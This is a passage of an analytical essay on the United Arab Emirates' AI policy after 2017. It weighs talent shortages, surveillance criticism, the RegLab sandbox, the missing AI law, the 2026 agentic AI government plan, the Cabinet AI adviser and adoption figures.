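In *The UAE eyes AI supremacy*, an analysis for the Middle East Institute in Washington, Sevan Araz (2020) questioned whether the UAE had enough specialists to do what it had promised. He credited Al Olama with training schemes for students but concluded that the country faced "steep talent deficits and a fledgling tech ecosystem". Araz was assessing the UAE's AI ambitions as a whole, including the 2031 strategy and the country's deals with Chinese and Israeli organisations. His criticism applies to the 2017 strategy only because that plan needed the same scarce specialists.

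The UAE had given Araz's institute a $20 million grant, The Intercept (2017) reported. In 2021 the UAE embassy was the institute's largest donor at $1.76 million, according to the Middle East Institute's *2021 Contributors* (2024), and the next largest gave $200,000. The institute states that it keeps sole editorial control over its work. UAE funding would give an author a reason to be favourable, so it casts more doubt on Araz's compliments than on his criticism. Halaweh's count of one specialised degree among 76 universities also supports that criticism, even though Halaweh admires the policy.

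Al Olama had already answered this objection in his interview with Johnson. He said that nations had risen through talent and resources, which favoured countries with large populations, but that a small country might need fewer clever people if it had one AI system that could "outsmart a thousand Nobel laureates".

His most interesting argument for the programme, and an unusual one for a minister in 2018, was that a small population matters less if AI can do the work of scarce researchers. But larger countries can use such systems too, so the UAE would overcome a disadvantage without necessarily gaining a lead. It would also depend on whoever controls the system and the chips that run it. The government would still need its own people who can recognise an AI system's mistakes, especially if it plans to use AI in every service.

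### Surveillance and rights

A government that uses AI to provide services has to combine a great deal of information about the people it serves. The records that let an office renew a licence without a form can also help the police track someone. This is a risk in any country, but critics of the UAE worry that residents there have few ways to discover or stop such use.

*Beyond Techwashing*, a 2024 chapter by Islam Al Khatib, argues that the UAE's AI policy is part of its security apparatus. It appeared in a collection from the AI Now Institute, a research group that is critical of the AI industry and has no evident tie to the UAE. The chapter's main example is G42, an Abu Dhabi company that Al Khatib says is involved in almost all of the country's AI applications. G42's chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser, and one of its companies works with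 the interior ministry on civil defence.

Al Khatib also links G42 to a messaging app used for spying. The text calls the app TikTok, but the Associated Press report it cites is about a different app, ToTok, and a co-creator who defended it. The text also cites a speaker at a 2023 panel who said that the UAE had bought products from the Israeli company NSO, which makes the phone-hacking spyware Pegasus. Araz, writing for an institute with a lot of UAE funding, had made a similar point in 2020, calling Israeli spying tools "a local favorite" among authorities who wanted to silence critics. Al Khatib cites a Human Rights Watch statement of 30 November 2023 titled "UAE: Mass Surveillance Threatens Rights, COP28 Outcome".

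The chapter's discussion of law and the press matters more for AI in government than its discussion of spyware, since a state can break into phones without automating public services. The UAE restricts trade unions, so employees have little power to contest how an employer uses AI. Its criminal code forbids people to pass government information to any organisation without a licence. In 2022 the newspaper Al Roeya, owned by a deputy prime minister's company, dismissed most of its staff after reporting on public anger over fuel prices. Under these conditions, a resident wrongly refused a benefit by an AI system may struggle to find out why, and a journalist who investigates may be taking a risk. Other governments are also less likely to hear about failed tests in Al Gergawi's laboratory.

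The Arab Reform Initiative raises a more general concern. Drawing on earlier research, it observes that national AI strategies tend to fit the technology to a country's existing political culture and do not lead the country to reconsider its priorities. If that is right, AI will strengthen the checks on power a state already has but will not supply any it lacks.

Most of this is criticism of UAE policy in general. Al Khatib quotes the 2031 strategy rather than the 2017 one, in the opening lines wrongly calls Sheikh Mohammed the first AI minister, and spends many pages on chips, China and Israel. None of it shows that the 2017 strategy or Al Olama's appointment caused any surveillance. But the objection applies to the 2017 text, in which the government promised to integrate AI fully into security services and offered a law on safe use without specifying whom it would bind.

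Supporters of the policy have given partial answers. In an essay for TIME, Al Olama proposed a few simple, universal laws for AI, modelled on the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to harm a human. Under these laws, an AI system that could treat only one of two critically ill patients would leave the choice to a person. That is sensible in a hospital, but it restrains the machine, while the critics are worried about the official who operates it. A camera system that identified a dissident and referred the case to a human officer would still comply with the rule that a person must decide.

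An opinion article in The National (2025) credits the UAE's model of government with "transparency by design". This would answer much of the objection if residents could see how an AI system used their data and reached decisions about them, but it would make the problem worse if it meant only that officials could see more of what residents do. G42 has denied the accusations that Al Khatib reports about its links with Chinese companies, but those are separate from the issue of domestic surveillance.

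At the November 2017 meeting where Al Gergawi offered the UAE as a laboratory, the World Economic Forum's council on human rights drew up four principles for machine learning: active inclusion, fairness, a right to understanding and access to redress. A resident would need the last two to challenge an automated decision. The Forum's account of the meeting records no commitment by the UAE to adopt them.

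## What the government did with AI after 2017

In the 2017 strategy, the UAE government promised a national AI council, training for officials, a law on the safe use of AI and the use of AI in all its services. The council and the training came fairly quickly, but a general AI law does not appear to have followed. In 2026, the government set a new target of running half of its work on AI within two years.

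### RegLab and the promised law

In November 2018, a year after offering the UAE to the world's experts as a laboratory, Al Gergawi announced RegLab. It would let companies test new technologies in a safe setting while the government worked out how to regulate them. Ryan reports in *UAE to develop laws to govern self-driving cars and artificial intelligence* that Al Gergawi told the Global Future Councils the UAE was "going to become a laboratory of legislations". He also said that governments' failure to update their laws had cost $4 trillion so far, but Ryan gives no source for the figure.

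The legal basis was a decree that the President issued on Al Gergawi's proposal. *Federal Decree Law No. (25) of 2018* (UAE Legislation, 2018) authorises the Cabinet to give an interim licence to any innovative project that uses AI or other new technology, if no existing law covers it, so that the government can prepare a law. The decree dates from September 2018 and is still in force, according to Legal Wires' *Federal Decree Law on The Projects of Future Nature*. Under a 2019 Cabinet resolution, the Cabinet approves a project and RegLab then issues the licence.

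The best-documented licences went to WeRide, a Chinese self-driving company. On 3 July 2023 the Cabinet gave it the country's first national licence for self-driving vehicles, with tests to run through RegLab, according to Gulf News' *UAE Cabinet approves testing of self-driving vehicles on its roads* (2023). In October of a later year, almost certainly 2025, RegLab allowed the company to operate taxis in Abu Dhabi without a safety operator, according to SceneNow's *WeRide Secures UAE Approval for Fully Driverless Robotaxi Operations*. Abu Dhabi's transport authority issued its first two permits for commercial driverless service in November 2025, the law firm Bracewell (2026) reports. RegLab has also licensed an electric cargo aircraft and, for the delivery company UPS, an electric vertical-takeoff aircraft, according to U.AE's *Regulatory sandboxes in the UAE*. Those two projects are more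 about clean transport than AI.

WeRide's taxis are good evidence that the scheme can work, since the company went from a test licence to permission for driverless rides in a little over two years. RegLab was also supposed to produce laws, but examples of those are harder to find. Dubai's rules for self-driving cars cannot have come from WeRide's tests under the national licence, because Sheikh Mohammed had announced them earlier in 2023, according to Just Auto. Abu Dhabi regulates driverless cars by permit and has no separate law for them.

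The UAE does not appear to have a general AI law. The fullest recent survey, *The new playbook for AI leadership* (Ray, Pan and Brens, 2026), published by the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, lists a 2021 law on personal data, modelled on the European Union's, and Dubai's rules on AI in health care and on autonomous vehicles. Dubai's rules do not apply in the free zones, which are business districts with their own regulations. A 2024 charter on AI has twelve principles, including human oversight, but it is not binding, and the country's ethical guidelines have no means of enforcement.

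Google paid for the report, and the UAE embassy funds other work at the centre that published it. The Atlantic Council says it controls its own conclusions. As with Araz's analysis for the Middle East Institute, the funding is a reason to discount the report's praise more than its criticism.

In 2017 the government promised a law on the safe use of AI. Nine years later, the closest thing to one is a non-binding charter. A country can still regulate AI well without an AI law, and Al Olama has argued against regulating everything that uses AI.

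### The council, the university and the first services

The government formed its AI council in 2018, chaired by Al Olama. The council is responsible for bringing AI projects into the federal government, and its subcommittees report their progress once a year, according to Ray and colleagues. More than 50 chief AI officers now work in public bodies across the country, so most parts of government have someone whose job is to promote AI, though the officers' authority varies. The council is not an independent check on AI, because the minister for AI leads it, though Ray and colleagues credit it with "an additional layer of oversight".

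*The Strategic Pursuit of Artificial Intelligence in the United Arab Emirates*, an admiring overview in the magazine Communications of the ACM, shows how the government kept several of the smaller promises. Senior officials took a course the government had developed with Kellogg College, Oxford. The first AI Everything summit, held in 2019, fits the yearly world summit on AI that Majed listed.

One early service was Rashid, a virtual agent built with IBM that answered questions about official procedures in Dubai. The health ministry released an app that monitored patients' data for signs of danger, and Dubai's health authority used AI in scans for tuberculosis. These pilots were useful, but they fell far short of "all services", and two of the three belonged to Dubai rather than the federal government.

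The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence was a bigger step for a country in which Halaweh had found only one specialised AI degree. It opened with master's and doctoral programmes, and 59 students from 25 countries received postgraduate degrees in June 2023, according to Bardsley in *Age of AI*. But the shortage of AI talent that Araz described in 2020 persisted. Ray and colleagues gave the UAE's pool of AI talent two out of five, their lowest score in any category, and cite a Stanford index that ranks the country 26th of 32 for its concentration of AI talent.

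### The agentic AI project

In April 2026, Sheikh Mohammed announced that the government would convert 50% of its sectors, services and operations to agentic AI within two years. Agentic AI systems carry out multi-step tasks with limited human direction. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, he spoke of "autonomous execution and decision-making". Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, a vice president of the UAE, oversees the project. Al Gergawi chairs the body carrying it out, which the announcement called a taskforce and later reports call a national committee.

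The new target covers fewer services than the old promise to use AI in all of them, but it requires the AI to do more. A chatbot that explains how to renew a licence would have counted as AI in 2017, whereas an agentic system would check the application, consult other departments' records and issue the licence. The target is still vague because the government has not published a clear rule for counting services, so one that millions of people use could count the same as one that a few dozen use. The Prime Minister also said he would judge ministers on how quickly they adopted the technology, which gives them a reason to count generously.

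Al Gergawi presented the plan to more than 400 officials on 20 May. His ministry was already running about 140 AI assistants, according to Aletihad's *UAE leadership's vision positions country as world's leading government in Agentic AI* (2026). The plan has five tracks: training, technology and data, internal operations, strategy, and public services. Al Olama leads the technology and data track. The training track is supposed to make 80,000 federal employees as productive as 800,000.

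That last figure is hard to believe. Al Gergawi cited studies in which AI raised productivity by more than 40% in some sectors, but a 40% gain would make 80,000 employees as productive as 112,000, not 800,000. The strategy track's target of a 100% improvement in the accuracy of decisions is odder still, because an office that already decides 80% of cases correctly cannot double its accuracy.

The strategy for agentic AI that the Cabinet approved on 25 November sets a more modest target for speed. According to *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026), it aims to cut the time government operations take by at least half, which would at least double their speed. Al Gergawi's plan in May was to make complex decisions ten times faster. The November strategy also aims to improve the quality and accuracy of the government's work by 90%, a target with the same problem as the one in May.

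In June, Al Gergawi spoke about the project again at a workshop for 600 employees of his ministry and the Presidential Court. He announced "a new phase" in which the government would convert half of its operations, procedures and services to agentic AI within the next two years, according to Sharjah24's *UAE targets 50% adoption of agentic AI across government by 2028* (2026). That target had already been announced, and in the Arabic account in the newspaper Emarat Al Youm (2026), he attributed it to the country's leaders, as he had credited Sheikh Mohammed with earlier strategies. The new goals were for the ministry and the Presidential Court, which are each to convert 75%. Officials were still saying "within two years" in November, but the two years end in April 2028, counting from the original announcement.

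Progress so far is mostly preparation. The Cabinet has chosen the services for the first phase, and in August more than 100 officials attended a workshop to launch the strategy track, according to Webindia123's *UAE advances integration of agentic AI across Federal Government* (2026). By September, a ministerial council was reviewing the second phase. On 27 November, seven months into the project, Sheikh Hamdan bin Mohammed, Dubai's crown prince and a deputy prime minister, said the goal was to move from testing AI applications to using them in daily government work, according to the Dubai newspaper Al Bayan (2026). His statement implies that some systems are already running.

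It is also unclear who is responsible when an agentic system makes a mistake. The project's principle is "human leads, AI enables", according to Noqta's *UAE Starts the Clock on Agentic Government* (2026). This suggests that an official remains responsible, but it is hard to reconcile with Sheikh Mohammed's talk of autonomous decisions. Dubai's rules for self-driving cars are much clearer, because they make the owner pay for all the damage in an accident. People who are wrongly refused a permit by an AI system need an equally clear rule about which office must correct the decision and pay for any loss.

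In *UAE Plans Massive Government Automation with Agentic AI* (2026), the OECD, which tracks AI incidents reported in the news, classified the plan as a hazard. It found no sign of harm so far, but thought that systems with so much autonomy in public services could plausibly cause some. The classification is not evidence that the UAE's systems are faulty.

### AI advisers to the Cabinet

Before the agentic project began, the Cabinet had planned to use AI in its own meetings. In June 2025, Sheikh Mohammed said a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the Cabinet in January 2026. It would also advise the boards of federal bodies and government companies, Bardsley reported.

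It is uncertain whether the system started on time. On 2 September 2026 the Cabinet approved "the launch and use" of the Cabinet AI Adviser System, which may be the same system under another name. According to *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins* (Al Amir, 2026), it consists of 32 AI assistants that analyse policies and laws, estimate their effects, look at what other countries do and make recommendations. They are also supposed to follow up on decisions around the clock. Al Amir's report mentions no predecessor, although the government would presumably have presented the September system as an upgrade or a replacement if an AI adviser had been at work since January.

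Responsibility is simpler here than in public services, at least on paper, because the system only recommends and the ministers decide. But a minister who receives 32 analyses before a meeting may not have time to check them, and one mistaken estimate could then shape a law for the whole country. Ashley Braganza, a professor at Brunel University in London, made a similar point about services to Bardsley, saying that a human caseworker may see a few dozen people in a day, while a biased algorithm could affect 10,000 loan applications in an hour. Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, was more hopeful. He said that people can now instruct AI systems to watch for particular biases and explain their decisions, which could make the systems fairer than any human. Both could be right, in which case the outcome would depend on whether anyone checks the explanations.

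### The federal authority and FedAI

Al Olama gained much more power in June 2026, when Sheikh Mohammed created the Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data and put him in charge. Ata (2026) reports in *New federal body to lead UAE's AI and digital government agenda* that the authority combines the AI Office, the Emirates Data Office and the digital government section of the telecoms regulator. As AI minister in 2017, Al Olama had to persuade other ministries to act, but he now leads an organisation that develops AI legislation, manages the government's data platforms and oversees the design of its digital services.

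The merger should make coordination easier, but one body will now both write rules for AI systems and help to run them. The authority reports directly to the Cabinet, whose members must meet the 50% target. That would make it difficult for the authority to halt a popular project because of errors. Ray and colleagues had recommended independent oversight the month before, and the new authority does not provide it.

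FedAI, which the Cabinet approved on 25 November, is a shared platform on which federal bodies can develop, approve and run agentic AI. According to Al Bayan, it hosts open AI models, whose weights anyone can download, on infrastructure the UAE controls, and gives officials supervised access to AI in place of tools they find online. This addresses the risk that an employee will send a citizen's file abroad by pasting it into a public chatbot. The strategy calls for at least 90% of the government's agentic systems to run on secure government infrastructure.

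The first 17 partners include Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon's AWS, IBM, Oracle and Cohere, as well as G42, whose chairman is the UAE's national security adviser. Keeping data inside the country protects residents' records from surveillance by foreign companies, but not by their own government.

Al Olama called FedAI a national enabler and said that governments keep their lead by investing in readiness and continuous learning. The platform has approval and suppliers, but the announcement includes no results from ministries using it. A personal assistant called Mira is due in March 2027, according to Al Bayan's account of the Cabinet meeting. It will let citizens, residents and visitors request government services in their own words.

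### Savings, rankings and adoption

In September 2026, the Cabinet reviewed results showing that federal bodies had completed more than 308 million digital transactions in a year through 1,633 services, and that 92% of customers were satisfied with the priority services, Al Amir reports. These are the government's own figures, and a digital transaction may involve no AI. Testing the 2017 claim that AI could save governments 50% would require comparing the cost of handling paperwork before and after AI, which these figures don't measure. When Sheikh Mohammed launched the agentic project, the government again promised lower operating costs but gave no percentage.

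Outside measures are more independent but answer different questions. Ray and colleagues scored the UAE's readiness for AI at 17.3 out of 25, which makes it an "advanced AI power" on their scale. They combined international rankings with their own reading of policy, marked each item from one to five, and averaged the items within five equally weighted areas:

| Area | Score out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Strategic vision | 4.0 |
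| Innovation ecosystem | 3.8 |
| Human capital | 3.3 |
| Industrial capacity | 3.2 |
| Governance capacity | 3.0 |

The UAE received a full mark only for its long-term vision statements. It scored 2.5 for ethics guidelines and their implementation. So it did best on announcing plans, and no item measured whether its public services had become faster, cheaper or fairer. The report also dates the 2031 strategy to 2017, which makes the original announcement look more detailed than it was.

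The most quoted adoption figure comes from Microsoft. At the February 2026 summit, Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the International Monetary Fund, cited it in *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence and Enhancing Countries' Preparedness* (2026), saying that 64% of the UAE's working-age population used AI, the highest rate in the world. By May, Al Gergawi was citing a newer Microsoft report that put the rate above 70%. Microsoft sells AI and is a FedAI partner, so it has an interest in high numbers, though they may still be accurate.

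The bigger difficulty is that the usage figures include uses of AI that have nothing to do with government. An accountant in Dubai who asks a chatbot to rewrite an email counts as an AI user, but this has no bearing on how well the government handles her visa. Wide use does not prove skill either. The UAE ranked last of 20 countries for AI literacy skills in a LinkedIn index that Ray and colleagues cite.

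Al Gergawi treats adoption as proof that the original plan worked. "None of this would have been possible without nine years of focused effort", he said in May, after tracing the effort back to the 2017 strategy and the appointment of the AI minister. His claim has some merit, because when agentic AI arrived, the UAE already had a minister, a council, an AI university and a legal route for licensing experiments, so it could act faster.

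The UAE's high rate of AI use in 2026 is not enough on its own to establish how much the 2017 strategy added, because one would expect a high rate there even without it. The country was rich and well connected, and it had offered digital public services since the start of the century. Expatriates make up 89% of its population, and many of them came for work in which AI is useful. ChatGPT and its rivals also spread through countries that had no AI minister.

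The agentic project is a better test, because ministries will convert their services in phases and the government has promised to assess the effects as it goes. If the government published costs, waiting times, error rates and successful appeals for each service before and after the change, outsiders could compare the services that had converted with those that had not yet done so.
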